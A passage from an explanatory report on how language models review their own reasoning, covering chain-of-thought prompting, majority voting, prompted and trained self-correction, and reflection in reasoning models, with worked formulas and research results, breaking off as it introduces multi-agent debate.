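# Chain-of-Thought, Multi-Agent Debate and Supervisor Architectures: How They Make Language Models Check Their Reasoning

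## What is reflective reasoning in a language model?

Reflective reasoning is a loose term for any procedure that makes a large language model (LLM) review its reasoning before it gives an answer. A language model usually writes its answer piece by piece and can only add to what it has written, not erase it, so any review has to be deliberately set up. There are three common ways to do this: one model writes out its steps and revises them, several models read and criticise each other's answers, or a supervising model divides up the task, assigns the parts and reviews the results. All three require extra computation, and researchers disagree about how much each improves reliability.

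### The basic terms

Models read and write tokens, units of text about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. To write each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again with the longer text as its input. The intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer are its chain of thought. These steps can affect the answer because they become part of the input for everything that follows. If a model writes "the previous chief executive left in March" and the date is wrong, the mistake can spread to later steps.

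The prompt is the text a model receives at the start, including the question, the instructions and any documents. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can draw on while it writes, including the prompt and what it has written so far. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, the tokens a model uses for thinking also count towards this limit. Anthropic's largest windows hold a million tokens, roughly seven or eight novels. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* reports that every model recalls information less accurately as its window fills, though the decline is much gentler in some models than in others.

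A language model usually picks the next token at random, weighted by the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers on different runs, called samples. Researchers can check a single answer by running the prompt many times and taking the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. Randomness also makes revision harder to study, because a model that changes its answer on a second look may have found a mistake or may just have sampled a different answer.

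Researchers test language models' reasoning with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an agreed way of marking. GSM8K has 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems in its test set, and HumanEval marks short programs by running them against tests. A model's accuracy is the share of questions it gets right. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such benchmarks mark only the final answer, so a model that reaches the right number by bad reasoning still gets full marks.

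Papers on this subject switch between two senses of the word "agent". In the debate literature, an agent is one copy of a model with its own prompt. Li and colleagues define it this way and allow all the agents in a system to share one base model, so a panel of five may be the same model given five different prompts. Engineers who build products usually mean something closer to Anthropic's definition, "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model runs a search or a program, reads the result and decides what to do next. A debater may have no tools, but a worker in a supervised team normally has both its own prompt and tools, so it fits both definitions.

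### When a review step helps

In this report, a step counts as reflection if it takes an existing answer as input and either keeps or replaces it, regardless of what, if anything, the model experiences. Such a step helps only by correcting wrong answers, and it can also replace right answers with wrong ones, so it is useful when the corrections outnumber the new errors.

Suppose a model answers a share p of questions correctly. A round of review makes a share a of the wrong answers right (the repair rate) and a share b of the right answers wrong (the breakage rate). Wrong answers make up 1 − p of the total, so the review adds (1 − p)a and takes away pb. Accuracy after one round is

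p + (1 − p)a − pb

and this is higher than p only while p is below a/(a + b).

With a repair rate of 0.2 and a breakage rate of 0.1, the threshold is 0.67. A model that starts with 50 right answers out of 100 repairs 10 of its 50 wrong answers, breaks 5 of its 50 right ones and ends with 55 right. A model that starts with 80 right repairs 4 of 20, breaks 8 of 80 and ends with 76. Although the repair rate is twice the breakage rate, review makes the stronger model worse because that model has more right answers to break and fewer wrong ones to repair.

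A useful baseline is a "review" that ignores the first answer and draws a new one. If the model is right 60 percent of the time on every question, this repairs 60 percent of the wrong answers and breaks 40 percent of the right ones, so accuracy stays at 60 percent. A high repair rate alone is therefore no evidence that a model found any errors.

The split into keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones goes back to *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024). In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) studied 29 models whose parameters anyone can download, and measured how often they fixed wrong answers (recovery) and broke right ones (harm). Two of the results show why starting accuracy matters. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, fixed 35.0 percent of its wrong answers on GSM8K and broke 19.1 percent of its right ones, and its accuracy rose from 17 to 43 percent. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B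 also fixed 35.0 percent, on a set of yes-or-no reading questions called BoolQ, and broke only 5.4 percent, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. Its starting accuracy was 0.89, above the threshold of about 0.87 that the formula gives.

That comparison is imperfect because the two models faced different tasks, and on a yes-or-no question any change to a wrong answer corrects it. Both models also date from 2024. Still, the direction of the effect is a concern for anyone adding a review step to a strong model. When more of the first answers are correct, review has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers it could change, so the share of correct answers it makes wrong has to be much lower for review to be worthwhile.

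The change in accuracy alone does not show what a review did. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers on GSM8K both before and after Zhang's review step, which kept every readable answer, 432 of them only by default. Phi-4-reasoning-plus also changed little overall, from 1,220 right answers to 1,216, but its review corrected 27 wrong answers and replaced 31 right answers with wrong ones.

In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculated how accuracy changes when a model reviews its answers repeatedly. If the two rates stay the same, each round multiplies the distance between accuracy and the threshold by 1 − a − b. With the rates above, that factor is 0.7, so the weaker model rises from 0.50 to 0.55, 0.585 and 0.61, while the stronger one falls from 0.80 to 0.76, 0.73 and 0.71. Both approach 0.67. The final accuracy depends on the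 quality of the review, not the quality of the first answers, and it reaches 100 percent only if the review never breaks a right answer. Yang and colleagues measured the rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy in the next several. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy across eight models and eight datasets. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, derived the same threshold for debate, where the other agents' messages take the place of the review.

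All the predictions for later rounds assume constant rates. The formula is exact for a single round with measured rates, because it only counts answers. For later rounds it is only a rough guide, and there are several reasons to expect the rates to change. For example, the wrong answers that survive a first review are probably harder, so later rounds should correct fewer of them. Yang and colleagues passed only the latest answer into each round and asked the question again, which makes constant rates more likely, and they concede that real self-correction can be much more complicated than their theory.

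The assumption looks even weaker in a debate, where it requires that an agent's chance of switching not depend on how many of the others disagree with it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own logs are evidence against this. In an artificial task where most agents started with the same wrong answer, an agent whose four peers all shared that answer gave it up 4.4 percent of the time. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced the peers' messages with text from unrelated questions, this rose to 63 percent.

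The wording of the request also matters. Zhang gave 11 models five different review instructions for the same set of first answers on BoolQ. All five lowered average accuracy. The neutral instruction lowered it least, and the more forcefully worded ones added more breakages than repairs. So the two rates depend on the model, the task and the instruction, and may not carry over to another setting.

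### Three places to look for mistakes

The three approaches differ in where the reasoning happens and what checks it for errors. One question can illustrate all three: which of five named companies changed chief executive in a given year? In this example, the second and fourth did. The fifth is easy to get wrong because it announced a new chief executive in December who took over the following January. A model that is right about each company 95 percent of the time, independently, gets all five right only about 77 percent of the time, which leaves errors for a review to find.

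A single model does everything in one transcript. It goes through the companies in turn, writes down what it recalls or finds about each, drafts a list and checks it. The rule it used for the second company is still in the transcript when it reaches the fifth, which helps with consistency. However, the checker is the same model reading its own text. Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) object in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* that self-review shares the blind spots of the original reasoning. They work for a company whose system relies on separate critics, so they have an interest in this claim, but the example supports it. A second look may well catch a mistyped year, but if the model counted an announcement as a change in its draft, it will probably do so again when it checks.

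In debate, each debater has its own transcript. It answers the whole question, covering all five companies, then reads the other debaters' lists and reasons and revises its own list. A vote or a judge settles the final answer. Disagreements between the lists help expose errors. If two lists include the fifth company and one does not, the debaters can argue about that company, and the one that noticed the January date can point to it. But if all of them count the announcement, the lists agree and nothing prompts the debaters to check again. Copies of the same model are likely to share such a mistake.

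A supervisor, which many engineers call an orchestrator, splits the plan instead. It gives each worker (or subagent) one company to search for, read about and report on, then combines the five reports. This kind of supervisor is unrelated to the monitors that watch AI systems for unsafe behaviour. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a larger case, a request for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. A team of agents found them by dividing up the work, but a single agent searching one step at a time did not.

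This arrangement lets each worker examine its part in depth. According to Anthropic, a worker may use tens of thousands of tokens on its part and return a summary of one or two thousand, which keeps the supervisor's own context window clear. But only one worker has looked at the fourth company. If that worker gets it wrong, the supervisor has no second list to compare and only a short report to judge by.

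Workers also cannot read each other's work. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues describe two workers who assume different fiscal years, one ending in December and the other in March, and a parent agent that combines their results without detecting the conflict. In the five-company question, one worker may likewise use the calendar year and another the company's financial year, or one may go by the date of the announcement and another by the first day in the job. The supervisor could then receive five answers based on three or four different definitions. It can guard against this by fixing the definition when it assigns the work, or by asking for dates along with the verdicts, but it has to do so unprompted.

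Debate and supervision can be grouped together for some purposes. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi does so because in both, some model call receives text from a separate line of reasoning. This never happens when one model thinks for longer or when a program counts the votes of independent samples. Debate and supervision differ in how much of the question each agent receives. Debaters each get the whole question, so their work overlaps, while workers under a supervisor each get a part, so their work usually does not.

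In practice the approaches combine. Debaters and supervisors are now usually reasoning models, which developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, so both debate and supervision include chain-of-thought reasoning. In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent thinks through its plan before it creates any workers, and the workers think again after each search to judge that result's quality and spot gaps. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Barry Zhang, Tianyi Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, all running an early version of one model, that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

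The approaches combine different numbers of model calls, which makes them harder to compare. Five debaters over three rounds make fifteen calls to answer the question about the companies. A supervisor with five workers makes at least seven, not counting searches: one to plan, five to investigate and one to combine the results. A single model can answer in one call, though that call may be very long. If the debaters do better, the reason could be that they read each other's arguments or that they had fifteen tries.

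## How does one model reason step by step and correct itself?

The single-model approach began as a prompting technique. In 2022 researchers usually introduced a language model to a new task by putting a few questions and their answers in the prompt. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added the steps leading to each answer. In one example, a man has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The ordinary version gives only the answer, 11. Their version puts the steps before the answer: two cans of three make six balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. After eight examples like this, a large model wrote out its own steps for new questions.

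### Why writing steps helps

With those eight examples, Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), set a record on GSM8K. It beat a version of GPT-3 that was specially trained on such problems and used a second model to choose among its answers. Accuracy improved most on problems with several steps, and improved little or fell on one-step problems. Only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more benefited. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. That size limit applied to models in 2022, but reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters now use long chains of thought on competition mathematics.

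Wei and colleagues tested some simpler explanations by altering the prompt. One prompt had the model write a row of dots before answering, to test whether it only needed to write more tokens. Another put the working after the answer, to test whether the working only helped the model recall relevant knowledge. Neither did better than answering directly. Asking for just an equation helped on problems of one or two steps but not much on GSM8K, where most of the difficulty is in turning the story into an equation.

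The design of the models explains why the working has to come before the answer and has to have content. Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on the results of the layers below, so the number of layers limits how many operations can follow one another before the next token appears, however hard the question is. A model can get around this limit by writing down an intermediate result, which becomes input at the bottom of the stack so that all the layers can work on it again.

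Repeated squaring is a good example. Each number in the sequence is the remainder when the square of the previous number is divided by 19, so starting from 2 gives 2, 4, 16, 9, 5, 6. Researchers believe that tasks of this type have no general shortcut that would let a machine do all the steps at once. A model that must immediately give the result of a hundred squarings has to fit them all into its layers, while a model that writes out the sequence needs only one squaring per step. Writing a row of dots instead would not help, because the dots are all the same and carry no result forward.

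Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, made this precise using circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision that answers at once can solve only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. If it first writes T steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, provided its internal representation of each token grows slowly with input length. They also trained small transformers on repeated squaring and two other inherently serial tasks. The models needed only a few layers when they wrote out steps, but otherwise needed many layers or failed altogether.

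The number of steps also matters. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that a chain much shorter than the input, growing only with the logarithm of the input's length, adds little power, while a chain about as long as the input adds considerably more on sequential problems. A later survey, *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), calls output length "a true computational resource". All these theorems show what some transformer could compute with the right parameters. They don't guarantee that training will find those parameters or that a given model's steps will be correct.

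A longer chain is also more likely to contain an error, because each step adds a small chance of one. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that had led one model to wrong answers. They found that 46 percent were almost correct, with only a minor mistake such as a miscalculation or a missing step. The other 54 percent showed a major misunderstanding or were incoherent.

### Voting over several attempts

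A model that makes a mistake in one attempt may not repeat it in the next. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, which samples several chains of thought for a question and picks the most common answer. With 40 chains per question, the method raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. The researchers reasoned that correct chains reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers. The method therefore needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

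Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to chains the model had rated more probable. With the probabilities adjusted for length, this scored 74.1 percent, no better than counting every chain equally. The model had assigned similar probabilities to all its chains, so the probabilities did little to distinguish right chains from wrong ones.

The gain from voting is simple to calculate when the samples are independent. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of five samples is right with probability 0.6. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

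10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

If each sample is right with probability 0.6, a majority vote of five samples is right 68 percent of the time, and a vote of 25 is right 85 percent of the time. If each sample is right with probability 0.4, a vote of five is right only 32 percent of the time, which is worse than a single sample, because voting strengthens whichever answer the model is already more likely to give.

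With more than two possible answers, the right one only needs more votes than the most common wrong one. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, define c as the share of a model's errors that fall on its most common wrong answer. If a single sample is right with probability p, the most common wrong answer has probability (1 − p)c, and a vote over many samples favours the right answer when p is above c/(1 + c). On a two-choice question, c is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If only a quarter of the errors fall on the most common wrong answer, as might happen with numerical answers, the threshold drops to 0.2.

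Average accuracy alone does not predict the gain from voting, because a model is rarely equally accurate on every question. Suppose a model taking a two-choice test is right 80 percent of the time on half the questions and 40 percent on the rest, for an average of 60 percent. A majority vote over five answers raises accuracy to 94 percent on the first half but lowers it to 32 percent on the second, or 63 percent overall. The same vote would give 68 percent if the model were 60 percent accurate on every question. If it always got the same 60 of 100 questions right and the other 40 wrong, voting would leave its accuracy at 60 percent.

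Nguyen and colleagues model this as correlation between errors. If ρ is the correlation between the votes of any two samples, n samples are equivalent to n/(1 + ρ(n − 1)) independent ones. When ρ is 0.2, forty samples are equivalent to about 4.5 independent ones, and adding more samples never raises that above 5.

Stronger models make fewer errors for a vote to correct. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) retested the method on two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. On HotpotQA, which asks questions that combine facts from several documents, going from one sample to twenty added 0.4 points for the smaller model, Flash-Lite. On MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, Flash-Lite improved up to about 10 samples and declined slightly beyond 15. The larger model, Pro, rose from 98 to 99.2 percent with 3 samples and to 99.6 percent with 15, which used roughly 15 times as many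 tokens as a single sample.

Loo's retest shows that voting is a poor use of tokens on questions a model nearly always gets right. Loo's conclusion that extra samples add noise once a model can already solve a problem goes further than these results support. Loo tested Flash-Lite on 250 questions, so each question is worth 0.4 points and a slight decline may be only one or two questions. Loo also had a second model choose the most consistent answer, whereas Wang and colleagues counted the answers, so the second model may have added some of the noise. Pro gained only 1.6 points, but that removed four fifths of its remaining errors. Voting can still help a lot on harder questions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from January 2025, went from 77.9 to 86.7 percent on a mathematics competition when its developers used voting.

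### Asking the model to check its answer

In 2023 several groups tried having the model find its own mistakes, which voting does not do, by writing a draft, criticising it and revising it. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used one model for all three steps, with a different prompt for each. When criticising, the model had to identify the passage at fault and suggest a specific change. It then rewrote the draft with all the earlier drafts and criticisms included in its prompt, and the loop ran up to four times.

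The results depended heavily on the task. For GPT-4, the share of dialogue replies that judges preferred rose from 25.4 to 74.6 percent. On a task that required fitting up to 30 given concepts into one sentence, its score rose from 15 to 45. On mathematics, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 percent, and GPT-3.5 did not improve. An error in a neat calculation is harder to spot than a missing concept, and ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics problems was "everything looks good" in 94 percent of cases. When Madaan and colleagues told the models which answers were wrong, the gains on mathematics rose to more than 5 points.

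*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) has the model try again after a failure. An evaluator decides whether each attempt has failed. If it has, the model writes a note on what went wrong, and the prompt for the next attempt includes the last few notes. On a set of HotpotQA questions, adding these notes raised the score by 8 points compared with showing the model only its previous attempt. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the method scored 91 percent, compared with 80 percent for GPT-4 alone.

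The evaluator used different information for each task. For HotpotQA, it compared each attempt with the correct answer, so the model learned that it was wrong from the answer key. For programming tasks, it ran tests that the model had written. In a simulated household game, it used a rule of thumb that flagged an attempt if the model repeated an action with the same result more than three times or took more than 30 actions. Only the HotpotQA evaluator needed the correct answer, which is not available when someone asks a question because they don't know the answer.

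Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, measured how much the answer key contributes. They ran the same kind of review in two versions, one that stopped as soon as the answer was correct and one in which the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The figures are percentages of correct answers, with at most two rounds of review. CommonSenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

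| Model and benchmark | First answer | Review with answer key | Review without it, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose with the answer key and fell without it. With the key, the loop never changes a right answer, so the breakage rate is zero and revisions can't lower the score. Even guessing would therefore look like self-correction. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a model that tried two of the other four after being told it was wrong would fix half its errors. That would raise GPT-3.5's score to 87.9 percent, close to the 89.7 percent that Huang and colleagues measured with the key.

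Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three quarters of the GSM8K questions, and its revisions made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. On CommonSenseQA the wrong options often look relevant, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to look for problems pushed it towards one of them. Changing the wording of the request reduced the damage but did not improve accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5 to 88.0 percent on GSM8K after one round with one instruction, and to 91.0 percent with another. The tests were small (200 questions for GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo, and 100 for HotpotQA), so a half-point difference is not meaningful, but the larger drops are hard to attribute to chance.

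Huang and colleagues also objected to the 30-concept task because the feedback prompt clearly told the model to include every concept, while the instruction for the first draft did not. When they put the requirement in the first instruction, the first draft scored 81.8, and the same self-correction procedure lowered the score to 75.1. Part of the original gain therefore came from stating the requirement clearly in the feedback prompt. This doesn't explain the gains on dialogue or code, where there is no single right answer that the model could change to a wrong one.

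The models in this dispute are now three years old, and the "yet" in the title was sensible. In Zhang's 2026 measurements, described above, some models gained from a prompted review and others lost. *ReFlect* (2026) reports weaker results. On 300 long reasoning problems, a reflection step produced a right answer in only 5 to 16 percent of cases, whether the feedback was a written critique, a set of rules or the output of a program. So models of about 70 billion parameters seldom found the right answer even after being told what was wrong. The paper also reports that checkers accepted 76 to 98 percent of wrong answers. That figure is harder to trust, because it covers even a checker with access to the correct answers, which should have accepted almost none.

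### Training a model to reconsider

Another approach is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. The answer key is still needed, but only during training. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to train a review step directly, with a method called SCoRe.

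They first tried a simpler method, showing Gemini 1.5 Flash examples of successful corrections, but the model mostly learned to leave its answers unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning on two attempts had the same result. This happened because, on the training problems, a model can earn full reward either by improving its answer on the second attempt or by getting the first attempt right and copying it, and copying is easier to learn.

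SCoRe makes copying less attractive in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt and penalises the model for letting its first attempt drift from what it would have written before training. This keeps some wrong first answers available to practise on. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α × (score of second attempt − score of first attempt)

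where a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0 and α is a positive constant. With α set to 2, for example, the second attempt earns 3 for fixing a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for staying wrong and −2 for breaking a right one.

On 500 mathematics problems, the untrained model's accuracy fell from 52.6 to 41.4 percent when it reviewed its answers, while the trained model's rose from 60.0 to 64.4 percent. Kumar and colleagues report the changes as shares of all problems. Dividing these by the shares of answers that were initially wrong and initially right shows that training raised the repair rate from 9.7 to 14.5 percent and cut the breakage rate from 30 to 2.3 percent. Most of the benefit came from learning when to leave an answer alone. By the formula a/(a + b), the untrained review helps only a model that starts below 24 percent accuracy, while the trained review helps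 a model that starts below about 86 percent.

Combining the trained review with voting also beat voting alone for the same amount of compute. A plain vote over 32 solutions per problem added 7.4 points, while drawing 16 solutions, revising each one once and then voting added 10.5. Kumar and colleagues trained and tested only one round of revision, so these results don't cover a second or third.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took a different approach, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It gave a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, mathematics, programming and logic problems and asked it to write its reasoning before its answer, without training a separate review step. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the reasoning and answer in the required format, regardless of what the reasoning contained.

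For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and training compared them with each other. An attempt's advantage, the amount by which training should favour it, was

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, then ignoring the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes everything in the correct attempts more likely and everything in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the attempts provide no training signal.

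During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its responses grew to thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other methods. In one attempt, it had squared an equation twice and was working through the resulting polynomial when it wrote "Wait, wait" and began again from the original equation. The word "wait" suddenly became much more common at one point in training. The growth in length was not entirely spontaneous, since both length and accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens.

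Rechecking could emerge without anyone asking for it, because an attempt that catches its own mistake is more likely to end in a correct answer and be rewarded. Training then reinforces everything in that attempt, including the catch. But a correct attempt with ten unnecessary checks gets the same reward as one with none, so training reinforces the unnecessary checks too. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, add that models already reflect occasionally before reinforcement learning, usually to little effect, so this training is better described as amplifying the habit than creating it.

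DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. The visible chain of thought was therefore trained partly to be readable, which doesn't settle whether it faithfully records how the model reached its answer.

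Learning to solve problems does not automatically make a model better at checking solutions. When Kumar and colleagues trained their model on single attempts only, the accuracy of its first answers rose to 61.8 percent but fell to 59.4 percent after the model reviewed them. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) similarly found that training small models only to produce solutions made little difference to how accurately they judged solutions, and sometimes made them worse at it. Training them to judge their own solutions made them far more accurate, even when judging other models' solutions.

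### Does the rechecking change the answer?

A reasoning model often reaches an answer, writes "wait" and continues for another page. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what this extra text achieves. They collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models, on five sets of mathematics problems, and had another language model mark every point where a possible final answer appeared. Human checkers reviewed a sample of the marks and agreed with 94 percent of them. The researchers counted everything after the first possible answer as reflection.

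More than 90 percent of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2 percent corrected a wrong answer. Reflection used 16.8 to 47.8 percent of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 2 percent figure understates how useful reflection is, because most of the answers reviewed were already right and the same answer could be reviewed several times. The change in accuracy is a better measure. If 70 percent of a model's first answers are right and reflection raises that to 73 percent, it has cut the number of wrong answers by a tenth, even after counting any right answers it made wrong. That is a small gain for up to half the tokens, but it may be worthwhile when errors have serious consequences.

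Kang and colleagues then asked why training on chains full of reflection produces better models if the reflection rarely changes anything. They took chains that stated the correct answer many times and cut them off at the first statement, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They trained two ordinary models on each version, keeping the total number of training tokens equal. The models trained on the longest version scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. First answers may have improved because each long chain showed the models several routes to the same answer.

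Counting from the first complete answer misses any mistake the model catches earlier. Long and colleagues instead used GPT-5 to label individual steps. Four reasoning models often used a third or more of their steps to comment on or question their own reasoning. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, 40 to 58 percent of those steps rechecked an earlier result, and most of the others changed the approach. About 85 to 95 percent of the rechecks found nothing wrong.

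The remaining 5 to 15 percent of rechecks did find something. A long solution may contain twenty rechecks, and at a rate of 10 percent, two of them would fix an error. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) suggests that these small repairs matter. Where a model explicitly corrected one of its own steps, the share of correct steps rose from 64 to 84 percent. The corrected versions went on to support a correct final answer 20 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the originals. So much of the useful self-correction probably happens before the first complete answer, where Kang and colleagues' method counts it as part of the first try.

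Many of the remaining rechecks are unnecessary, and a system can skip some without harm. Long and colleagues built a store of past rechecks, labelled by whether they had found an error. When a model began a new recheck, their system looked up similar ones and inserted a short instruction to move on if those had rarely found errors. This cut token use by up to 20.3 percent with no loss of accuracy. Kang and colleagues used a cruder rule, stopping soon after a plausible answer appeared, which cut token use by 24.5 percent but lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points.

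In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that everything after the first solution does more harm than good. They compared the first solution in a chain with the alternatives that follow it, leaving out cases where both were right. For Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME, 79.1 percent of the remaining cases were wrong both times, 15.5 percent went from right to wrong and only 5.4 percent went from wrong to right. All five models showed the same pattern, on AIME and on a set of difficult science questions. These figures imply a repair rate of between 1 and 8 percent, but the breakage rate can't be calculated from them because they omit the right answers that stayed right.

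Kang and colleagues found a small net gain, while Jiang and colleagues found a clear net loss, although both tested Qwen3-8B and used the 2025 AIME. The most likely explanation is that they measured different things. Kang and colleagues compared the model's first answer with its final answer. Jiang and colleagues scored the later solutions directly, and a model can write down a bad alternative and still return to its original answer. The small gain is more relevant to someone who sees only the final answer.

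Jiang and colleagues' other experiments tell us more about why late corrections fail. They traced which errors had led to which and found that fixing an original error slowed the appearance of new ones, while fixing only its consequences did not. They also inserted text at different stages of the chain to point out an early error. When they inserted it during the first solution, Qwen3-8B genuinely corrected the error 67.1 percent of the time. When they inserted it during later solutions, 64.2 percent of the model's responses changed the wording but kept the faulty logic, and 31.1 percent left the error in place. By then the model has written pages that depend on the mistake, and all of that text is input for what it writes next.

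### When longer thinking stops helping

More thinking tokens help until the model has enough room to finish a solution, and much less after that. Nguyen and colleagues measured this by capping the number of tokens that each of several open models could write. Accuracy was close to zero when the cap was too short for a solution, rose steeply around the length of a typical solution and then levelled off. They fitted this S-shaped curve with the formula

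accuracy = p_max × g^κ / (g^κ + g₀^κ)

where g is the cap, p_max is the accuracy with unlimited room, g₀ is roughly the median length of a solution and κ sets how steep the rise is. Suppose p_max is 0.9, g₀ is 1,000 tokens and κ is 4. Then 500 tokens give an accuracy of 5 percent, 1,000 give 45, 2,000 give 85 and 4,000 give just under 90. The second thousand tokens add 40 points and the next two thousand add about 5. A harder problem needs a longer solution, which moves the curve to the right, so a budget that wastes tokens on one question can be far too small for another.

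This curve never turns down, but other research finds that accuracy often falls when chains get long. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), plots of accuracy against length often look like an upside-down U, and wrong answers tend to have longer chains than right ones. Part of this is a selection effect. Hard questions produce both longer chains and more errors, so a comparison across questions would show long chains doing badly even if length did no harm. The two kinds of study also vary different things. Nguyen and colleagues varied how much a model was allowed to write, and a model can stop before it reaches the limit, so a higher limit can do harm only if the model keeps writing.

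According to the survey, reasoning models may write tens or hundreds of times as much as ordinary models on trivial problems, for almost no gain. The survey also describes models failing to recognise that they have reached a correct answer, then continuing to check it or abandoning it without good reason. Jiang and colleagues' method stops after the first solution and adds an extra check at uncertain points inside it. It cut tokens by 38 to 70 percent and raised accuracy by up to 19 percent. Because the method makes both changes at once, the accuracy gain does not show exactly how much harm later solutions do.

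Nearly all of this evidence comes from math and science questions with short answers, and from open models that are weaker than the best commercial models of late 2026. Stronger models may be better at stopping once they have checked enough. But training will still encourage extra checking wherever it rewards correct answers and doesn't penalize length.

A separate review step also leaves fewer tokens for reasoning, because the model must read its draft before it can improve it. Nguyen and colleagues count reading and writing against one fixed token budget. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a question of 200 and a draft of 600, a fresh attempt has 1,800 tokens for reasoning and a revision has 1,200. On the curve above, where solutions typically take about 1,000 tokens, that lowers the expected accuracy of a new solution from 82 to 61 percent, so the draft has to be informative enough to make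 up the 21-point difference. A revision also produces only one answer, so there is no vote to correct its errors. Debate allows a vote, but each debater has to read several drafts instead of one.

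## How does debate between models change an answer?

In a debate, each agent reviews its own answer alongside its peers' answers, which may not contain the same mistakes. The exchange can correct wrong answers, but it can also turn right answers into wrong ones.

### The original procedure

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the version that most later work copies or modifies:

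1. Each agent answers the question independently and gives its reasoning.
2. A program copies the other agents' full responses into each agent's prompt.
3. Each agent writes an updated answer, using the other solutions as extra information.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds. If the agents still disagree at the end, the most common answer wins.

All the agents revise at the same time and none has a special role.

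Du and colleagues tested debate with three agents and two rounds, using the version of GPT-3.5 behind ChatGPT in March 2023. They compared it with a single answer, a single model reviewing its own answer, and a majority vote among agents that never read each other's work. The figures are percentages. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. The biography score is the share of known facts about computer scientists that the model's biographies matched.

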